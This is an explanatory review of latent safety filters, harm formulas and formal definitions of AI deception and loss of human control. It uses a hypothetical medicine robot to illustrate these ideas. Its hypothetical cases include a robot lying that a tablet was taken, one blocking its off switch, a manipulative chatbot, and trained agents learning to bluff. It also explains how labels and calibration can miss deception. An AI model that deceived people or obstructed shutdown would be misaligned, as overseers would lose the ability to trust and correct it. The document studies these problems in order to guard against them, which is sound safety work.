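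The projector improved AnySafe's results in the car test. With it, the average of AnySafe's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states was 94 per cent, and its backup actions kept the car safe for 92 per cent of the starting states. When the researchers compared the world model's latent states directly, without the projector, these figures fell to 76 and 84 per cent.

AnySafe had to keep chocolates away from whatever region the user's picture showed as a real robot arm swept them across a table. In 30 replayed sweeps, the chocolates came too close less than 2 per cent of the time. The filter also recognised a forbidden region between two others, while three separately trained fixed filters all missed it.

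However, the training labels determine what counts as similar, not the user. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on labelled positions of the car in one test and the chocolates in the other. Given a photograph of two tablets in the woman's palm, such a filter would probably respond to the tablets' position and ignore their number. The method also assumes that the picture resembles something in the world model's training data.

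Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, describe a filter that lets the user state the constraint in words. It reduced violations in simulated tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, and it transferred partly to constraints that were missing from its training. They point out that spilling a liquid or putting something heavy on a fragile surface can't be expressed as a distance, so a person or a model still has to judge when a failure has occurred. They tested eleven vision-language models, which take both images and text, as judges.

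Freezing the guardrail gives less protection under either design, because whoever supplies the picture or the sentence still decides what the frozen networks guard against.

### What conformal calibration promises

Classifiers make mistakes, so a margin of exactly zero may not be the right threshold. Conformal calibration, which JEPA-Shield uses to set its margin for prediction error, can also set a filter's threshold so that the filter misses at most a chosen share of failures. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain how in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

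Suppose the filter gives every proposed action a danger score $s$ and refuses the action if the score is at least $\tau$. The designers collect $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training, score them, and choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$. They then set $\tau$ to the $k$-th lowest of those scores, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. With 99 unsafe actions and a miss rate of 5 per cent, $\tau$ is the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of scoring below $\tau$ and getting through. In general,

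$$\Pr(s_{n+1} < \tau) \le \delta.$$

This bound does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. It would hold even if the classifier produced random scores, and the filter would then refuse about 95 per cent of all actions. With a better classifier, the bound on misses is the same, but the filter typically refuses fewer safe actions.

The 5 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the designers might have collected. With the set they did collect, the true miss rate could easily be 2 or 10 per cent. Stricter limits need more failures to calibrate on, since $n$ must be at least $1/\delta - 1$. A limit of one miss in a thousand requires at least 999 examples, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. A laboratory could perhaps produce a thousand examples by spilling sweets, but not by giving people overdoses.

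The bound assumes exchangeability, which holds if the calibration failures and the new failure come independently from the same distribution, and if the designers fixed the scoring method before seeing any of them. A planner's search can break this assumption here, as in JEPA-Shield. Refusing an action protects people only if the backup action is safe, which Mootz and colleagues include as a separate condition.

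In practice, the guarantee may cover only part of the filter. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the similarity measure but applied the resulting threshold to the value network, assuming its errors were small. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) instead calibrated a limit on the world model's uncertainty, so their filter also avoids unfamiliar situations.

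For harms like deception, the bound's main limitation is that it covers only what the labellers called unsafe. If they marked every false statement about a dose as safe, the filter could let all such statements through and still meet its 5 per cent limit.

### From spilled sweets to leaked files

Language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, can do harm that a camera would not show. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each step looks harmless, but together they leak data. The paper's dataset contains 357 traces, which record an agent's steps in order, from 40 tasks.

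In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail on these traces. A frozen language model converts the text of each step into numbers, and a small world model predicts the latent state that would follow the agent's next action. From that prediction, one output estimates whether the action would cause a hazard immediately, and another estimates whether the steps so far are leading to one. The training target for the second output is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 before that.

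DreamGuard's targets are simpler than a safety value because they record only how soon a failure followed in the traces. A safety value, computed with the safety Bellman equation, indicates whether the best available action could still prevent a failure. DreamGuard can block or pause an action, but it has no backup action.

For training, Lin and colleagues checked and kept the step-by-step labels that came with the dataset. They also tested DreamGuard on three other benchmarks that mostly lacked such labels. For these, the language model GPT-5.1 proposed the first hazardous step in each trace, two people reviewed the proposals independently, and adjudication settled their disagreements. The reviewers chose exactly the same step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. They used a narrow definition, which required a concrete hazardous outcome and excluded actions that merely looked sensitive or controversial.

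| Test data | Unsafe traces caught (%) | Safe traces wrongly interrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, the source of the training data | 96.3 | 3.7 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 29.4 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2 | 13.6 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 | 9.8 |

The first row is impressive, especially because DreamGuard stepped in an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 safe and 27 unsafe traces, so a single trace would change either rate by almost four points. The other rows show what happens when exchangeability fails. Lin and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on safe SafetyDrift traces and reused them unchanged, and the false alarm rate ranged from 3.7 to 29.4 per cent. Calibrating on safe traces is meant to limit false alarms and does not bound the rate of missed hazards.

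The researchers also ran DreamGuard live alongside an agent based on GPT-5.1. The share of 48 unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 19 to 73 per cent, while the share of 52 harmless tasks that the agent completed fell only from 94 to 90 per cent. Much of DreamGuard's performance seems to come from its world model. When they removed it and scored each step separately, the false-alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8 to 73.7 per cent.

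In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) kept the safety Bellman equation and the backup action but used no human labels. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation. A simulator computes the failure margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge when ReGuard supervises driving, and the budget minus the cart total when it supervises online shopping.

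In the simulated driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for a similar guardrail with access to the true state and 40 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart under $50 from seven of eight starting points, as did GPT-4o without special training.

The driving tests provide good evidence for looking ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor on whether the next action would cause a crash. Even with a strong recovery policy, this monitor barely raised the rate of safe arrivals, because it detected danger too late for the car to steer away. ReGuard, by contrast, overestimated its own ability to recover, and recognised only 56 per cent of the actions that led to failure even when it tried to correct them.

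In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so its task was to persuade the driver. Safe arrivals rose from 45 to 64 per cent with an ordinary driver, and from 26 to 42 per cent with one who listened only to urgent advice. With the second driver, ReGuard emphasised the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters. This was reasonable when there was an obstacle, but the failure margin measured only distances, so training would have rewarded a false warning just as much if it made the driver turn the right way.

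Latent safety filters have spread from kitchen and driving tasks to tasks involving files and budgets, but they still learn from clearly defined failures. Reviewers can usually identify the step at which a file was leaked or a sweet was spilled. None of these systems learned from labels for deception or for a person's loss of control over a machine.

### The case for labels

The best argument for extending the method to such harms is that recognising a harm is easier than defining it. A nurse who watches a recording of the medicine robot can say that a visit went badly without having a theory of harm. She can also use information that the robot didn't have, such as what the woman said the next morning. She could label the tablet crushed into the woman's tea as unsafe even if no rule-writer had thought of it. A classifier trained on enough examples of hidden medicine might then recognise medicine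 hidden in soup.

Freezing the classifier makes auditing possible. The critic in LeCun's design keeps learning, so last month's test results may no longer apply. A frozen classifier always gives the same output for the same latent state. An independent inspector could keep a private set of labelled cases, count how many the classifier misses, and repeat the test on every new version. The designers would also have to freeze the encoder so that the latent coordinates keep their meaning.

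Such an audit measures the filter's behaviour but doesn't explain it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that information about hazards in a latent state may be compressed, mixed up with other information or hard to audit. An inspector could learn that the filter had missed 3 of 100 test overdoses, but might not be able to tell why, or which others it would miss.

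### What the labels have to be like

The approach depends on people being able to give the right labels. An image alone may not be enough, as with the empty pillbox. Labellers who have the woman's medical records can tell whether she took her tablet, but the classifier can learn the difference only if the latent state also contains that history.

Labellers also have to roughly agree. The DreamGuard reviewers disagreed about the exact step in 12 to 20 per cent of cases on the benchmarks they labelled, even with a narrow definition of a hazard. They would probably disagree more about whether the robot harms the woman by letting her skip a tablet that makes her feel sick. Her nurse might say it does, while her daughter might say it doesn't. Someone has to decide whose label to use, which is one reason to ask whether this approach is value learning under another name.

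The classifier also needs enough examples of failure. Tabbara and colleagues deliberately filled their simulated dataset with accidents, and 89 per cent of its 5,000 trajectories contain at least one violation. Engineers could likewise stage evenings on which the robot blocks the wall switch, but they can't stage a way of escaping control that nobody has thought of. They would have to hope that the classifier generalises to it from the staged examples.

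Deception is especially difficult to label because it can fool the labellers too. Suppose the robot falsely tells the woman that her doctor has doubled the dose. A reviewer who hears the recording but has no copy of the prescription will probably mark the conversation as safe. Training on that label teaches the classifier to accept confident false statements like this one. If the same reviewers label the calibration data, the classifier's failure to flag the lie won't be counted as a miss.

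## Defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened

A classifier trained on labels can learn only about harms that people notice. The guardrail can instead define harm with a fixed formula and have the system learn only the quantities in it, such as how a drug affects a patient. The leading formulas are based on the idea that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

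With such a formula, the designers of the medicine robot would not have to foresee every way it could cause an overdose, because the formula depends on what happens to the woman and not on how the robot caused it. The formula also separates facts from values, so engineers can improve the predictions without changing the definition of harm, and anyone who dislikes the definition can read it and object.

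### Comparing two courses of events

Suppose the world model predicts that the woman will be dizzy at ten o'clock. The robot may have caused this by giving her two tablets, allowed it by standing by while she took a second tablet herself, or prevented something worse by taking away a third tablet that would have put her in hospital. Her state at ten could be the same in every case, so a cost based only on that state would be the same too. A constraint against dizziness would therefore rule out taking away the third tablet as well as giving her the two.

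Storing the history in the state would help, but the history doesn't show what would have happened that evening if the robot had acted differently. Researchers describe such alternatives with a structural causal model, which consists of variables, equations that compute each variable from its direct causes, and probabilities for hidden factors that the equations don't explain. For example, let $A$ be the number of tablets the robot gives and $E$ the number the woman has already taken unobserved. Her total dose is $D = A + E$. An intervention sets one variable, such as $A$, to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

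You work out what would have happened otherwise by inferring the hidden factors from what did happen, changing the action and recomputing the rest. If the robot gave one tablet and a blood test shows a dose of two, $E$ must have been 1. If the robot had given none, she would have had the right dose. Before the blood test, the robot could only have averaged over the possible values of $E$.

### Counterfactual harm

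Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this comparison into a formula. They compare an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, which provides the counterfactual baseline. When the outcomes form a discrete set, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $x$ is the situation beforehand, $y$ is the actual outcome, and $U$ measures how well off the person is. The probability is the chance that the default action would have led to outcome $y^*$, given what actually happened. The maximum with zero counts only the cases where the default would have been better for the person, so gains in some cases can't cancel losses in others. A planner has to choose before the outcome occurs, so it would use the expected harm, averaged over the outcomes it predicts.

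Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, who are allergic to it. Richens and colleagues assume that whether a patient would recover untreated, resists treatment 1 or is allergic to treatment 2 are independent of one another. Out of 100 patients, the results are:

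| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive under either treatment. With no treatment as the default, and $U$ equal to 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills ten people but saves ten more than treatment 1 does, so a system that maximises survival is indifferent between the two, whereas doctors favour treatment 1.

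Richens and colleagues break the tie by maximising $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the system's aversion to harm. Any positive $\lambda$ favours treatment 1. But a large enough gain can outweigh this penalty. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. Unless $\lambda$ is above about 12, it multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A tight limit on expected harm would rule out that gamble, however large the expected gain.

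They also applied the formula to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, based on randomised trials. Compared with the dose that reduces symptoms most, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduced the improvement by only 2 per cent. However, no trial shows how a patient given one dose would have responded to another, so the harm figures depend on how the model assumes a patient's responses to different doses are related.

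### Why scoring outcomes can fail

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it is the expected value of some function $J(a,x,y)$ of the action, the situation and the outcome. They prove that any factual objective can lead to needless harm after some change in how actions produce outcomes. Rewards learned from human feedback are usually factual, and so is a guardrail cost that scores predicted states.

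The theorem requires a situation with a default action and at least two others. For any two of these actions, the best outcome of one must be better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has lower expected harm and at least as high an expected utility. Retraining after the change doesn't help if $J$ stays the same.

The proof constructs two environments in which each action has the same outcome frequencies in one as in the other. Two of the actions have equal expected utility, but which one is more harmful depends on the environment. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both environments, so it must permit the more harmful action in one of them. A constraint that uses only outcome frequencies could not distinguish the two environments either.

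The theorem shows that such changes are possible, but not how often they occur. A designer could record causes of death and penalise fatal allergic reactions, which would distinguish the two treatments in the example. The theorem implies only that the new cost would fail under some other change.

The proof also creates a difficulty for the formula, because a system that uses it can distinguish between two environments that produce the same data only if somebody gives it the right causal model. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. In the disease example, the share of patients harmed can't exceed either the share who would live untreated or the share who die when treated, so the bound is 0.2 for both treatments. A guardrail based on the bound would never understate the harm, but it would give no reason to choose treatment 1 over treatment 2.

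### Choosing the baseline

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the woman has already taken tonight's tablet without the medicine robot detecting it. Let her welfare be 8 if she takes one tablet in total, 5 if none, 2 if two and 0 if three.

| Robot's action | Expected welfare | Expected harm, compared with giving nothing | Expected harm, compared with giving one tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 5.3 | 0 | 2.7 |
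| Give one tablet | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Give two tablets | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

Giving one tablet is worse than giving nothing only if she has already had hers. In that case, her welfare is 2 instead of 8, a loss of 6. The probability of this is 0.1, so the expected harm is 0.6. If the baseline is to give nothing and the guardrail permits no expected harm, the robot will never give her a tablet, even though one tablet is best for her on average. If the baseline is to give one tablet, leaving her without medicine counts as harm.

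Philosophers call a version of this the omission problem. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, yet it seems wrong to say Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default is to keep the clubs. For a shop assistant whose customer has paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over. A passer-by and a nurse who both fail to give the woman her tablet would likewise have different defaults. Choosing the robot's baseline therefore involves judging what it owes her.

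Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions: the person ends up below the default level, and the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extended this to degrees of harm:

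$$\text{harm} = \max\{0,\ \min(d, u') - u\},$$

where $u$ is the person's actual utility, $d$ is the default level and $u'$ is the utility of the better outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the largest resulting value counts.

The two definitions give different results for the disease. Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default level and calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are patients who die under treatment 1 but would have lived under treatment 2. Richens and colleagues answer that people would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful to them. This seems to match ordinary usage.

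Beckers and colleagues object more convincingly that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody would count as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a harm of zero means only that an action is no worse than itself. If the doctor has a duty to treat, the default should be the standard treatment. The reply is sound, but it leaves the designer to work out which duties apply. Both groups leave the choice of default to whoever uses the definition.

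A designer could limit harm relative to several baselines instead of relying on one. If the robot had to keep expected harm below 1 relative to both baselines in the table, its only option would be to give one tablet, which is the sensible choice. But each added baseline can rule out more actions, and eventually none may be left.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Now suppose the robot gives the woman two tablets. If it had given her nothing, her daughter, who has misread the label, would have given her two a minute later. The woman gets the same dose either way, so the basic formula returns zero harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It would be a serious loophole in a guardrail, because a planner could inflict any injury it expected somebody else to inflict.

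Richens and colleagues close the loophole with a second version of the formula, which counts harm only along chosen causal paths. The designer can hold the daughter's actual behaviour fixed and change only what the robot does. The daughter gave the woman nothing, so the woman would not have overdosed if the robot had acted differently, and so by this version the robot harmed her. Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a general definition of causation, which lets an investigator hold any set of variables at their actual values. They object that choosing paths case by case lets the modeller tailor the answer.

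Richens and colleagues respond with a case in which the general definition overcounts harm. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. The definition still implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because if you hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt.

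Sometimes the only reason to act is to prevent something worse. An automated car may steer into a safety fence, injuring its driver slightly, to avoid a crash that would have injured him badly. If the comparison holds fixed the fact that the crash didn't happen, the manoeuvre looks purely harmful. Beckers and colleagues therefore separate harm from "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Richens and colleagues would count all the causal paths here. Either method can give a sensible answer once a person has decided which comparison matters, but a planner would need a rule for deciding.

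Forbidding harm along every path is not a good rule. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, give an example with two equally large groups of patients. A treatment's direct effect hurts the first group and its side effects help them, while the reverse is true for the second group. The rule would forbid this treatment because each path harms half the patients, even though nobody ends up worse off.

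Applying the general definition of causation is also likely to take time exponential in the number of variables, as Beckers and colleagues show. They expect real cases to involve only a few variables, which is plausible for court cases. But a world model's latent state can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a designer would first have to extract a small set of meaningful variables from it.

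### What a latent world model must supply

To use any of these formulas in a planner, the designer needs predictions about interventions, a baseline action and a measure of each person's welfare. A JEPA can predict the results of different actions, but running it once with the planned action and once with the baseline may not be enough.

Those predictions must reflect what actions cause. If the nurses in the training videos withheld tablets from patients who already looked ill, the model might learn that withholding a tablet makes people ill. The videos must also contain enough examples of the baseline action. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls internally coherent but causally wrong predictions "counterfactual hallucination" and warns that the risk is greatest for actions unlike those in the data.

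Even perfect predictions for each action don't show how the same person would fare under both. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this for any model trained only on what actually happened. Its simplest example can be read as being about welfare. Suppose that under one action each person's welfare is a random number $u$, evenly spread between 0 and 1. Under the other action, either everyone's welfare is still $u$ or everyone's is $1-u$. The data look the same in both cases, because welfare is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under either action. But switching actions harms nobody in the first case, while in the second it harms half the population, by an average of 0.25 across everyone.

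The same paper offers a partial solution for physical systems. Once a system has taken action $a$ in state $z$ and observed the real outcome $z_{\text{real}}$, it estimates the result of a different action $a'$ as

$$z_{\text{real}} + \big[P(z, a') - P(z, a)\big],$$

where $P$ is the world model, which predicts the average result of each action. If a hidden current pushed a boat two metres off course, the method assumes that the current would have pushed it about as far on another heading. In tests on four simulators, this raised the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the model explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent.

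That is good evidence that latent world models can answer some counterfactual questions, but it covers the cases in which the harm formula is least needed. The method works when the hidden factor and the action act separately, so that changing the action has nearly the same effect every time. If welfare is proportional to the outcome, harm is then the difference between two average predictions. In the disease example, by contrast, a hidden allergy determines whether the treatment cures or kills. *Counterfactual World Models* reports that its method fails on a similar interaction, in which a hidden fault scales the effect of a command. In two simulators with such faults, the method's squared error was about twice that of an ideal prediction that ignored the observed outcome.

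Another option is to train on pairs of outcomes that share the same hidden factors, which *Look Back* (2026) proposes for reinforcement learning. A simulator can produce these pairs by replaying the same random events with a different action, but nobody can do this with a real patient. *Look Back* also suggests recovering the hidden factors from ordinary data by running a generative world model backwards. This needs further assumptions because, as *Counterfactual World Models* proves, ordinary training doesn't determine which hidden factor under one action corresponds to which under another.

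Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute harm with learned models and use it to choose actions. Their method estimates the average and spread of results for each action, then penalises the estimated share of people whom the action leaves worse off than a reference action would. In an example with four patients and two treatment stages, surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms half the patients on average. Using medication at the second stage instead lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

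To get from averages to a harm rate, Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between a person's results under the two actions. With bell-shaped results, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

where $r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation under the chosen action, $r'$ and $\sigma'$ are those under the reference action, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the chosen action is better by 0.5 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 36 per cent if $\rho = 0$, 13 per cent if $\rho = 0.9$ and almost zero if $\rho = 0.99$. The data can't determine $\rho$, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Their method reduced harm in simulations, and they also applied it to data on HIV treatment, where nobody can check the true harm rate.

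### The measure of welfare

All these methods assume that a measure of welfare has already been chosen. Li and colleagues use a clinical outcome, and Richens and colleagues use survival or the reduction in symptoms. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which studies what an AI system's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects to cause, assumes that experimenters track a variable with two values, one good and one bad. These measures are reasonable for a trial of one drug but less suited to a household robot, which affects many more parts of a person's life.

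The choice can reverse which action the guardrail allows. The table above gives the woman a welfare of 5 if she goes without her tablet. Suppose this is her nurse's estimate, and her daughter puts it at 9 because the tablet makes her mother feel sick. Using the daughter's estimate lowers the expected harm of giving nothing, compared with giving one tablet, from 2.7 to 0. It raises the expected harm of giving one tablet, compared with giving nothing, from 0.6 to 1.5. If expected harm is limited to 1 against both baselines, the robot must give the tablet under the nurse's estimate and withhold it under the daughter's.

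A measure of welfare can also leave things out. If $U$ covers only physical health, secretly crushing the prescribed tablet into the woman's tea counts as harmless when the tablet improves her health. The secrecy would count against the plan only if $U$ included her interest in knowing what she swallows and the model predicted whether she knows.

When a plan affects several people, somebody must also decide how to combine the results for each person. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Adding up everyone's welfare favours killing him. If the default is that everyone stays in their present state of health, only killing him counts as harm. This verdict matches most people's judgement, but it depends heavily on the choice of default, since the five patients will die without the organs. If the default were that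 patients receive the care they need, leaving them to die would count as harm too.

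## Defining deception and loss of human control

The medicine robot could deceive the woman, or stop her from switching it off, without lowering her welfare on the measure its designers chose. Researchers have therefore defined deception and loss of control separately from harm. Their definitions also depend on what would have happened if something had been different, but most don't need a measure of her welfare.

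### When a false belief counts as deception

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, defined deception for structural causal games. These are structural causal models in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are the agents' utilities. An agent $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\varphi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
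3. $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

The definition bases belief and intention on behaviour. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that $\varphi$ is false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the agent would be just as content with the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

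*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Its opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

Suppose the opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat. The honest policy of retreating when weak earns the signaller $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$ on average. Always defending earns $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$, so the signaller bluffs. When the signaller is weak, the opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed strength, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. It also intends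 to prevent the attack, since if no attack could happen, it would earn more by being honest (3) than by bluffing (2.9).

Sahbane and colleagues trained agents in this war game and in a betting game, where the signaller can earn a reward only by influencing the other player's bets. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive in both. One remedy removed the signaller's influence on the other player during training. This produced the best honest policy in the war game, but in the betting game the signaller learned nothing, because telling the truth also influences the other player. The other remedy, shielding, tests each improved policy for deception and adopts only those that pass. It found the best honest policy in both games.

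These results are a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, the target's policy never changes, and the test runs through every possible situation, which would be impossible in a real home. Shielding also has to start from a policy known to be honest.

### The robot that says the tablet was given

Suppose the medicine robot's task cost is the number of minutes until the woman is in bed, and she won't go to bed until she thinks she has had her tablet. The robot has dropped the tablet under the fridge, and fetching another would take 20 minutes. The task cost is 20 if the robot tells her the truth, and 0 if it says she has already swallowed the tablet with her tea.

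To detect the deception, a guardrail would have to change one thing at a time in the world model and predict what follows.

| Condition | Change to the model | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that she has had the tablet | She sees it under the fridge | She stays up instead of going to bed |
| The robot does not believe it | The robot sees her swallow the tablet | It says the same words, so they don't depend on the truth |
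| The robot intends her to go to bed | She goes to bed at once whatever it says | Honesty also costs 0, so the lie gains nothing |

The physical scene is not enough for any of these tests, because a woman in bed and a tablet under the fridge could equally be the result of her own forgetfulness. To test her belief, the model has to predict what she would do after seeing something she hasn't seen. To test the robot's intention, engineers have to run the planner again with her response held fixed, and compare the lie with an honest plan. A robot that played the same recorded sentence every night at nine, whatever its effect, could cause the same false belief without intending to. The guardrail would therefore need the plan, the task cost and an alternative plan, as well as the predicted state.

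Because a planner of LeCun's type has an explicit task cost, engineers can rerun its search and find out which prediction its choice depended on. By contrast, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that it is often unclear which beliefs to attribute to a language model, for instance when it is playing a role. The woman's beliefs are harder to determine with either kind of system, because cameras record only what she does.

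The definition also covers true statements that mislead. If the last tablet is on the floor, the robot can truthfully say "your pillbox is empty". This still counts as deception because the definition depends on what she believes, not on whether the sentence is true.

The definition misses some lies. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that behaviour can't reveal a person's belief if they would act the same way whether the proposition was true or false. If the robot falsely tells the woman that her son rang, and she would have spent the evening the same way regardless, the lie doesn't count as deception under the definition, though she would probably say it was deception if she found out.

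Researchers also dispute whether deception requires intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it without intention, as signalling that systematically produces beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. The belief must conflict with the signaller's own but need not be false. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses another broad definition, by Park and colleagues, which covers any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. It concludes that such a definition can help classify risks but is too coarse to establish that a system chose its behaviour because it would mislead someone.

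The broader approach seems better for a guardrail, which is meant to protect the woman, not to assign blame. It also avoids rerunning the planner. But a rule against every plan that leaves her with a false belief would require the robot to correct all her mistakes, including those about her neighbours. Designers would have to list the subjects that matter, such as her dose, her doctor's advice and the robot's power switch. Sahbane and colleagues' test requires a similar choice because it checks for deception about one given proposition.

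### What people mean by loss of control

There is less agreement on how to define loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in the literature and found them too diverse to yield a common one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead bases control on people's ability to set goals and achieve them. On that basis, the paper notes, AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control.

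The formal measures differ in similar ways. Carey and Everitt ask whether a person can stop the machine when she needs to, and Heitzig and Potham ask how many goals people can reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure how much an action changes the machine's own abilities and use this as a proxy for the action's wider effects.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a machine that acts, may receive a request to shut down, and then acts again. Let $H=0$ mean that the person requests shutdown, let $S=0$ mean that the machine shuts down, and let $U$ be the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They call a machine "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

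- Obedience: $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$. If the person requested shutdown, the machine would certainly shut down. The "do" marks an intervention, so the condition applies even on evenings when she makes no request.
- Vigilance: whenever $E[U \mid o] < E[U_{S=0} \mid o]$, the person requests shutdown. Here $o$ is what she can observe, and $U_{S=0}$ is her utility if the machine stops.
- Caution: $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. Stopping the machine would not leave her below the neutral level on average.

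These conditions partly specify the "submission to humans" that LeCun wants as a guardrail. A robot parked in front of its wall switch fails the obedience condition. If it falsely tells the woman that the switch is broken, it remains obedient because the switch still works, but vigilance fails because she won't reach for the switch when she should. Caution rules out a robot that makes itself indispensable, for example by making sure it is holding her up whenever she might want to stop it.

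Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable machine gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. She asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and it does. Her expected utility is therefore no lower than if the machine always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would give her at least 0.

They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the machine would still do at least as well as shutting down if the person's values and behaviour changed, provided that she stayed vigilant. Their example of a machine that lacks this property is a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but stops exactly when it should because it has worked out what the user values. If the user simply wanted to be obeyed, this chatbot would have an expected utility of −1, compared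 with 0 for shutting down.

Carey and Everitt give proofs but no experiments. They propose using their conditions as constraints on whatever the system maximises, which in theory suits a planner well. But the definitions of vigilance and caution both include $U$, the person's true utility. They acknowledge that anyone who knew $U$ could build a machine to maximise it directly, and would need shutdown requests much less. They reply that the definition gives approximate methods a precise target. For example, designers could keep the person vigilant by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, and could encourage caution with attainable utility preservation.

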